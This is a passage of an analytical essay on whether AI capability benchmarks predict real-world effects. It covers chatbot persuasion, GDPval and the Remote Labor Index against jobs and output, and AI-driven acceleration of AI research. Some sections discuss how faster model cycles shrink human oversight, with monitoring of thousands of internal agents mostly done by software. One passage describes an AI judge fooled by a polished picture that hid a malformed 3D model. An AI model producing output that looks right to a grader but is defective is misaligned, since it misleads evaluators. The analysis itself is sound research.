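But much of this evidence is about campaigns that have to attract an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. If 2 percent of 100 million weekly users did so, they would have two million such conversations a week, compared with about 1.1 million in total from the advertisement in Chen and colleagues' calculation. A slight political slant in a popular assistant would therefore reach many people, and it could arise from training without anyone at the company intending it.

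Another large unknown is how the effects of repeated conversations combine. In the 2026 follow-up, a single conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points. If such effects add up, twelve conversations about an issue would shift someone's view by about 23 points. If later conversations only repeat what the person has already heard, the total may stay near 1.9. Experiments with single conversations can't distinguish between these possibilities. The same question is open for older media. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and accumulate over many. Trust might strengthen the effect of repeated conversations, especially among users who come to depend on a chatbot, or people might learn to discount what it tells them.

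On present evidence, the attention argument is the better guide to one-off campaigns aimed at strangers. The measured response to the advertisements was tiny, and most of the effect on those who did respond would fade within months. The argument is much weaker for assistants that people already consult, but the case for alarm about them is largely untested, so it would be a mistake to assume that the effect is large.

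A longer experiment could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign people to one, four or twelve conversations over a year, have some of them also talk to a chatbot arguing the other side, and measure their opinions six months after the last conversation. If the effect grew with the number of conversations and persisted in people who also heard the other side, that would support the view that current tests understate the danger. If twelve conversations had no more lasting effect than one, there would be much less reason to fear that small effects build up over time.

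Accounting for attention requires a different study design, because anyone who joins a year-long study has already agreed to pay attention. A campaign could offer its chatbot in randomly chosen towns, then compare the official vote counts there with those in other towns. The result would reflect the people who ignored the offer, the response of rival campaigns and what voters told their neighbours. For general-purpose assistants, the most useful evidence would be records of how often users raise politics unprompted, how long they stay on the subject, and what they would otherwise have read or watched. If those conversations were rare and brief, the attention argument would apply to these assistants too.

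## Do tests of work skills predict effects on jobs and output?

Effects on paid work are easier to check than effects on opinion, because governments already measure jobs and output. Some tests now give models the kind of work people are paid to do, rather than exam questions, so researchers can compare the scores with what has happened in the economy.

### How testers choose and grade the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for which OpenAI chose occupations using national statistics. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of American GDP, and looked within each for the occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation qualified if a language model, using a government database, judged at least 60 percent of its tasks to be digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

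Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quotation from a price list. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For a public set of 220 tasks, specialists in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score when the test launched, at 47.6 percent.

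These judgments are noisy. Human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, and some could probably tell which work was the AI's, since the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included its name. Presentation also affected the grades. Claude stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on individual jobs that professionals have already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240 projects. In one, a professional had turned a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The average project took 28.9 hours and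 cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent, or six projects.

Both tests leave out work that is hard to grade in isolation. GDPval has no tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. The RLI excludes physical work and projects that require contact with the client or take time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Neither test covers, for example, a bookkeeper finding out why a supplier's invoice is wrong.

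Scores on GDPval and the RLI have both risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent on the RLI.

| Test | Best score at launch, 2025 | Later high score, 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins or ties) | 47.6% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
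| Remote Labor Index (projects completed) | 2.5% | 15.8% | 6.3% |

Early reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. The difference is trivial, since the margin of error with 240 projects is about 5 percentage points either way. Progress on GDPval has become harder to track. OpenAI left it out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, has tested Astra on GDPval tasks, but its version ranks models against one another without using the human experts' work, so it can't show how close the models come to matching those experts.

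### Why one model can get 85 percent and 6 percent

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9 percent of comparisons on one test and completed 6.3 percent of projects on the other. Someone who saw only one of these results might expect mass layoffs or little change, depending on which one it was.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that produces documents and spreadsheets, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison published by the research group Epoch AI. RLI evaluators must be able to judge the result by eye or ear, so the test leans towards design, animation, audio and 3D modelling, where current AI models are weaker. The AI models also had to work without some of the usual tools, because Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the test's Linux computers.

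Another possible reason is that a client needs the whole project. If a project has 17 parts and a model has an independent 84.9 percent chance of getting each one right, it would complete the project only $0.849^{17}$, or about 6 percent, of the time. Incomplete work was common among the first agents tested. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* records missing or truncated material in 35.7 percent of failures and amateurish quality in 45.6 percent. But if the number of parts were the main problem, one would expect longer projects to fail more often, and the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a human needed. Models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a professional, yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons depend on success falling as tasks take humans longer,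 which holds for coding.

Elicitation affects scores on both tests. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and its layouts raised its GDPval win rate by 5 percentage points. The first RLI agents had one hour per project. By 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The rise in RLI scores from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects better set-ups as well as better models. Better set-ups alone were not enough, since Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent despite having a longer time limit and more software than the first agents.

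Using an AI judge to track automation more cheaply can also introduce grading errors. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. On newer models, it still produced nearly the right ranking, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the human figure. A judge can be fooled when a defect is visible only to an evaluator who opens the file. For a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

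Even an accurate automation rate doesn't show whether using the model saves money. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If its chance of success doesn't depend on a project's price, it saves a client an average of $100 per attempt (15.8 percent of the average price of $633), before subtracting the cost of running it. A client who tried it on every project and used the full budget would lose money, even before paying someone to check the results. But actual spending was probably below the limit on most projects, and a sensible client would send the model only the work it is good at, such as logos or sound effects. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of all the projects when the client always uses the cheapest method that works. It leaves out spending on failed attempts, so it measures the savings of a client who knows in advance which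 attempts will succeed.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean that AI could replace whole jobs, because the test tasks are clearly specified and separate from the rest of a business. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. The same amount of work might still require fewer people. The number of people employed would depend on how much more work customers would buy at a lower price, which neither test measures.

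### What firms and workers have done so far

In November 2025, 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in any part of their business. By July 2026, that share had risen by about a fifth, to 22 percent. The best RLI score rose sixfold over roughly the same months.

The survey counts a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional email the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around it, so use could deepen a great deal without changing the figure. It also counts firms rather than individuals, who have adopted AI faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts population-level adoption of generative AI at close to 53 percent within three years of its mass-market launch. It estimates that by early 2026 the technology was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. GDP mostly misses that kind of benefit because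 it measures spending. Adoption also differs greatly between countries. Bengio and colleagues think it is probably still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the same models could have quite different effects there.

Employers have begun to name AI as a reason for job cuts. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such cuts in the United States in the first half of 2026. This is a small number compared with the well over one million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month. The count is also a poor measure of AI's effect. It may include cuts that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway, and it misses companies that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

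For that reason, it is better to look at young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up much of the work. The paper did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy.

A gap of about 19 percent can arise even if every young person has a job. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed occupations and 100 in others, but 10 of the first group find work in the second, employment is 90 in exposed occupations and 110 in the others, which is a gap of 18 percent. This is interference again, because the workers who moved lower employment in one group and raise it in the other. They may well be worse off if their new jobs pay less or teach them less, but that is a different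 harm from unemployment.

Remote work could also explain part of the gap. Jobs done entirely on a computer tend to be exposed to AI, and they are also the easiest to do from home. If beginners are hard to train remotely, firms with remote staff may have hired fewer of them even without AI. Researchers could test this by comparing equally exposed jobs that differ in how much of the work people do at home. If the gap were just as wide in jobs where everyone comes to the office, remote work would be a weak explanation.

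In September, Wu (2026) reported a contrary finding for graduates. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since graduates can take jobs outside the exposed occupations, and a study of all graduates would then show less harm than a study of those occupations. But the disagreement and the remote-work explanation are both reasons not to treat the 19 percent as a measurement of what AI has done. It is a warning sign, because if firms are using AI for the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn, one would expect to see an effect among beginners first.

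Researchers could help test this by comparing GDPval scores for each occupation with later changes in hiring. If the scores predict effects on employment, hiring should later change most in the occupations where models improved most, after adjusting for remote work and interest rates. With only 44 occupations and a few years of data, this comparison could detect only fairly large effects.

### More code, but few more releases

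Software should be the easiest field in which to predict output from tests. AI developers have concentrated on coding, the tests are unusually realistic, and programmers adopted the tools early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

A simple model shows how a large gain in one step can shrink by the end of a process. Let $a$ be the share of the work behind a release that consists of writing code, and suppose that AI makes this step $k$ times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then increase by a factor of

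$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

An increase of 180 percent means $k$ is 2.8. With $a$ at 36 percent, the formula gives 1.30, or 30 percent more releases. Under the same assumptions, even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. Once coding was nearly instant, a better coding score would add almost no releases, but a tool that halved review time would still add some.

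Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures fit this model but don't prove it. Some of the extra code may be poor or unnecessary, and some may belong to projects never meant for release. The download figures also suggest that people have limited use for new software. If 30% more applications compete for the same users, each developer could be worse off, with little benefit to the public.

The results show that an accurate test of coding ability can still lead to a badly wrong forecast of output. Models had become much better at writing code, and programmers were using them, but a forecaster would also have needed to know how long the other steps of development took and how much demand there was for more software.

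### Adding up tasks with Hulten's theorem

Economists face the same problem when they estimate the effect of AI on a whole economy. The best-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who published it in 2024 in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a result named after the economist Charles Hulten. If an activity makes up a share $s$ of the economy and its cost falls by a fraction $c$, then total productivity rises by approximately

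$$s\times c$$

To see why, imagine an economy that spends $100, including $4.60 on tasks that AI can help with. If AI makes those tasks 14.4 percent cheaper, it frees 66 cents to produce other things, so the economy can produce about 0.66 percent more. The rule assumes well-functioning markets and small changes. If AI halved the cost of tasks that make up half of all spending, the rule would give a gain of 25 percent, but the true gain would be at least 33 percent, because the old output would take only three quarters of the resources.

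Acemoglu built up each number from two others:

$$\underbrace{0.199\times0.23}_{\text{share of tasks}}\;\times\;\underbrace{0.27\times0.535}_{\text{cost saving}}\;\approx\;0.046\times0.144\;\approx\;0.0066$$

The 19.9 percent is the share of tasks exposed to AI, which he took from Eloundou and colleagues' (2023) ratings of job descriptions. The 23 percent is the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, which comes from research on computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024). The 27 percent is the average labour saving in two early studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of the affected work, so the saving in total cost is smaller. The result is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

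This was a forecast, made with evidence about models that are now far out of date, and it can't be judged until well into the 2030s. But its inputs can be updated. GDPval offers one way to do so. Suppose that an expert who needs $H$ hours for a task first lets a model try, spends $r$ hours checking the result, and starts again from scratch if it isn't good enough. If the model's work is acceptable with probability $w$, the expected time is

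$$r+(1-w)H$$

Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours and checking the model's work takes one hour. At the launch score of 47.6 percent, the expert needs 4.7 hours on average and saves a third of the time. At 84.9 percent, the expert needs 2.1 hours and saves 71 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated possible savings in a similar way and found that models could reduce both time and cost. The table shows how a 71 percent saving would change Acemoglu's estimate, alone and combined with other changes.

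| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, from 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 71% | 4.6% | 38% | 1.7% |
| The same, with half of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 10% | 38% | 3.8% |
| The same, with twice as many tasks exposed | 20% | 38% | 7.6% |

The last row would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year, which is enough to notice. Capability tests inform some of these inputs much better than others. They are most useful for estimating exposure, since a model's actual performance is better evidence than a rating based on a job description. They also help estimate the labour saved, but GDPval's figure is optimistic because the test gives the model everything it needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave less context. The calculation also assumes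 that an hour of checking catches every serious mistake.

The fraction of tasks worth automating depends mainly on costs and decisions that the test doesn't measure, including the cost of fitting the model into a firm's systems. In the table, raising this fraction from 23 to 50 percent more than doubles the gain, even if models' capabilities stay the same. Surveys of firms give more direct evidence about this fraction than tests do.

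A small gain in productivity could still conceal a large structural effect, because the theorem adds up gains without measuring who receives them. On Acemoglu's original inputs, AI saves 27 percent of the labour in 4.6 percent of tasks, which is about 1.2 percent of all work. Roughly 160 million people are employed in the United States, so this is equivalent to about two million full-time jobs there. Acemoglu did not forecast that all these people would be laid off, and firms might give them other work. But two million layoffs concentrated in a few occupations would show up in the statistics, even though growth of less than 0.07 percent a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

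### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's sum covers existing tasks that AI makes cheaper, but new technology also creates tasks. Computers, for example, replaced many clerks but created work for programmers and people who run websites. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, frames the economic question raised by the RLI's rising scores as a contest between growing AI capabilities and a growing human comparative advantage. Comparative advantage means that people can still earn money at whatever they are least bad at relative to machines. A benchmark made from past jobs cannot include work that doesn't exist yet. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter, but warns that some, such as new ways of manipulating customers, may raise measured GDP while making people worse off.

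Another reply is that firms may reorganise around AI, as factory owners did around electricity. The studies behind the 27 percent measured people who used AI within jobs that otherwise stayed the same. Reorganised firms could shorten the review and approval steps that seem to hold back software releases, which could raise the saving well above what tests of single tasks would suggest. Reorganisation would take years, so this is a better argument against treating 0.66 percent as a ceiling than against Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. The slow rise in the Census figures gives his side some support for now, though the figures don't show how deeply firms have reorganised.

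The reply with the largest potential effect is that AI could speed up science. Making existing tasks cheaper raises productivity once, whereas faster discovery would raise its growth rate, so the gains would compound. If productivity normally grows by 1 percent a year and AI raised that to 1.2 percent, the economy would be about 2 percent more productive after ten years than otherwise. That is about three times Acemoglu's figure, and the gap would keep widening. Acemoglu thought major effects of this kind were unlikely within his ten years. New drugs and materials face the same problem as software, but with much longer delays, because they still have to go through trials, factories and regulators. AI research has fewer of these delays, since a better method can go into the next model within months.

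## Do tests of AI research skill show whether AI progress is speeding up?

An AI model that is good at AI research can help build a better model, which can then help build the next one. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems can design and develop their successors without human help. For AI research, unlike persuasion or paid work, a developer's safety rules include both a test of ability and a measure of the outcome, so it is possible to check how well the test predicts the outcome.

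### Why the pace of AI research has structural consequences

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted an expert workshop in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The experts disagreed about how likely such a surprise was, and some thought that using AI for research was a mundane extension of existing software tools. If they are wrong, a company or state could pull far ahead before its rivals noticed.

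Fear of that outcome gives every developer a reason to automate its research first. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front, and that rivals could cheat on a joint pause because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic is applying the one-agent test for structural risk to its own situation. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to carry on, though that doesn't make it wrong.

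Faster research also leaves less time for oversight. Suppose a company brings out a new generation of models every 20 weeks and needs 8 weeks to examine each one properly. If the interval falls to 4 weeks, two more generations will exist by the time the examination ends. The company can examine less or hand more of the work to AI. Anthropic already relies heavily on automated monitoring of the roughly 30,000 AI agents that do research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, mostly by other software, and passes about 50 of them (1 in 2,000) to people.

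### Two ways to reach OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI sets two thresholds for self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. At that level the company has to tighten its security. It reaches "Critical" in either of two ways:

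- **Leading indicator.** OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent.
- **Lagging indicator.** AI causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company can sustain this pace for several months.

At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

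The leading indicator is about ability, so it could in principle give a warning before the pace changes, but OpenAI doesn't say which test a superhuman research scientist would pass. The lagging indicator is easier to interpret but arrives late, because the faster pace has to last for "several months". OpenAI's example of that pace is one new model generation in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations, or made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before it could say that the pace had lasted.

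Research could also speed up a great deal without any superhuman agent, if many ordinary agents helped many people. METR (2026), in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, similarly thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. OpenAI's lagging indicator would catch such a speed-up only if it reached fivefold. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, or two years of progress in one, so a company could cross it and still be far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

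### How good models are at research tasks

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

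The company warns in a footnote that the size of the factor depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that readers should not treat it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is still informative because each started from the same code, and it shows very fast improvement at a task where someone else has chosen the goal and a computer can score every attempt.

Anthropic also tested a more open problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the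 problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The ability to choose the next step in an investigation is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments in real investigations when a colleague had taken an unproductive turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the human's next step was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

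### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude at least collaborated closely on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

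*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 nodes, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

This index is closer to an outcome than a test score is, because it describes real work. But a model rates how much supervision each task received, and errors in those ratings would distort the index. The rater also belongs to the same model family as the models it rates. The sharp rise depends partly on where the AL4 threshold is set. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in February and just above it in August, the index would jump even though the work had changed only a little. The index also doesn't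 measure how long tasks take. A task that Claude leads may take a tenth as long as before, or just as long with less human effort.

### How fast the models are improving

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in the card that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times.

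METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the newest and most detailed evidence. It is the source of the estimate, mentioned earlier, that progress had become about twice as fast. METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The calculation compares two slopes:

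$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

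The estimated speedup can depend heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to start, if few models come after that date. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows this with figures that Anthropic published in the spring. If the faster trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, because Mythos Preview then dominates the new trend. METR's later estimate is more robust than either of these because it uses several more models, including three that Anthropic finished between July and October and has not released.

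Epoch AI finds no such bend among released models. The best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The two findings could both be true if the acceleration is recent and shows mainly in unreleased models, which is thezvi's reading, or if Anthropic has sped up while its rivals have not. The "twice as fast" claim also depends on a point at the top of the index representing as much progress as a point lower down, which capability scales don't guarantee.

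METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Taken at face value, and assuming that the causes simply add up, this gives

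$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx1.7$$

Anthropic's pace of progress may have nearly doubled, with AI responsible for only part of the speed-up. This could explain part of the disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the answer depends on whether one counts the whole speed-up or only AI's share. Both estimates are uncertain enough that either could be above or below a doubling. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

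### Why a fiftyfold gain on one task becomes a twofold gain overall

Mythos Preview's factor of 52 and METR's factor of about 2 can both be right. Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for software releases, applies here too, where $a$ is the share of research that AI speeds up and $k$ is the factor by which AI speeds it up.

Suppose that 60 percent of AI research becomes 50 times as fast and the rest is unchanged. The overall speed-up is $1/(0.4+0.6/50)$, or about 2.4. Raising the factor from 50 to 500 would bring it only to 2.5, because nearly all the remaining time goes on the other 40 percent. Extending the gain to more of the work has a far larger effect:

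| Share of the work that becomes 50 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.4 |
| 82% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 8.5 |

A test like Anthropic's training exercise measures $k$, the speedup from AI, for one kind of task. Once $k$ is large, the pace of research depends almost entirely on $a$, the share of the work that AI has sped up, and a higher score on the same exercise adds very little information about $a$. On these assumptions, research would reach the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold when $a$ was about 82 percent.

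Limits on computing power, research judgment and human review may hold back the rest. A model can write the code for an experiment in a minute but still has to wait for the experiment to run. Someone also has to judge which experiments are worth running and which results to trust, and Anthropic says Claude is still far behind people at this. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of its code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study of the company's workforce in which AI agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Leaving agents idle may be sensible because it costs little, but the long waits suggest that faster agents alone would not help much.

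The same reasoning makes other figures from Anthropic look less dramatic. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), in a note that other METR staff dispute, argues that it still implies researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one standard economic model, if coding and other work each took half of a researcher's time, 8 times as much code would multiply total output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. But a commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that if the other half were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then mean that much of the extra code went to work that contributed little to research, such as quick trials of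 ideas that people would otherwise have dropped.

Employees' own estimates are higher still. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the true effect of Mythos at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. A twelvefold gain on 52 percent of the work, with the rest unchanged, would produce METR's figure of 1.9, so the employees could be right about the tasks they had in mind.

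They could also be badly wrong. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, before most of the current tools existed, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Uplift now seems to be large, but these refusals make it harder to measure. The newer trial probably understates it, because the developers who expect to gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse.

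### Whether the bottlenecks will hold

A fixed bottleneck limits how far research can accelerate, but it may leave a lot of room. Suppose that one generation of models takes 20 weeks to build and that each generation helps to build the next in 20 percent less time. The total time for all of them would be

$$20+16+12.8+\cdots=\frac{20}{1-0.8}=100\text{ weeks}$$

so an unlimited number of generations would fit into less than two years, which is absurd. Something has to stop the series. If training and checking a model always takes at least 4 weeks, the interval settles there. But it would fall to about 4 weeks within eight generations, after some 83 weeks, and 4 weeks is the pace that OpenAI uses to illustrate its Critical threshold.

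The most important assumption is the steady 20 percent. If the easiest improvements come first, each generation might save less time than the one before, and progress could level off long before it reached the 4-week floor. Anthropic accepts that its trends may be the early part of a curve that flattens, though it thinks this unlikely. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or new methods that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

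### Evidence that comes from the companies being measured

Anthropic chose the training exercise, the research problem and the tasks in its index, and its own models graded some of the results. METR is independent and took no payment, but it worked from data Anthropic supplied and about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

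Anthropic's interests could bias the numbers in either direction. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a story about AI that builds better AI might attract investors. But crossing its own threshold would bring new obligations. METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

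That is a fair reason for secrecy, and it means competition limits what the public can learn about its effects. Outsiders can still make one check later. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as strong as METR's estimate implies, the best score on Epoch's public index should start to climb by clearly more than 14 points a year once companies release models of that strength. If the score keeps rising at the old rate, either the acceleration was smaller than METR thought or it did not last.

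## Can tests of one model show what many AI systems do together?

Suppose ten employers each use a screening system that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good candidates. If the systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, and nearly every good candidate who applies to all ten gets several offers. If all ten employers use the same model and get the same verdict on each candidate, a tenth of good candidates get no offers. In both cases, a good candidate who applies to all ten receives one wrongful rejection on average, and a tester who examined any one of the systems would find the same error rate.

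Real systems fall somewhere in between. Let $e$ be the error rate, $n$ the number of employers, and $\rho$ the fraction of candidates on whom all the systems give the same verdict. If the systems err independently on everyone else,

$$P(\text{all reject})=\rho e+(1-\rho)e^{n}$$

If $\rho$ is only 1 percent, one good candidate in a thousand is rejected everywhere, ten million times the rate if errors were independent. The result depends almost entirely on $\rho$, which no test of a single system measures.

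If one employer switched from the shared system to an equally accurate one with independent errors, the share of good candidates whom every employer rejects would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. Because one employer could make that much difference, the harm looks less structural by the one-agent test. But that employer would have too few vacancies to hire most of the good candidates whom only it accepted, and it may have a good reason to stay with the shared system.

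### When a more accurate algorithm lowers the quality of hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

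Their theorem shows that, however accurate the firms' evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their evaluators. The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

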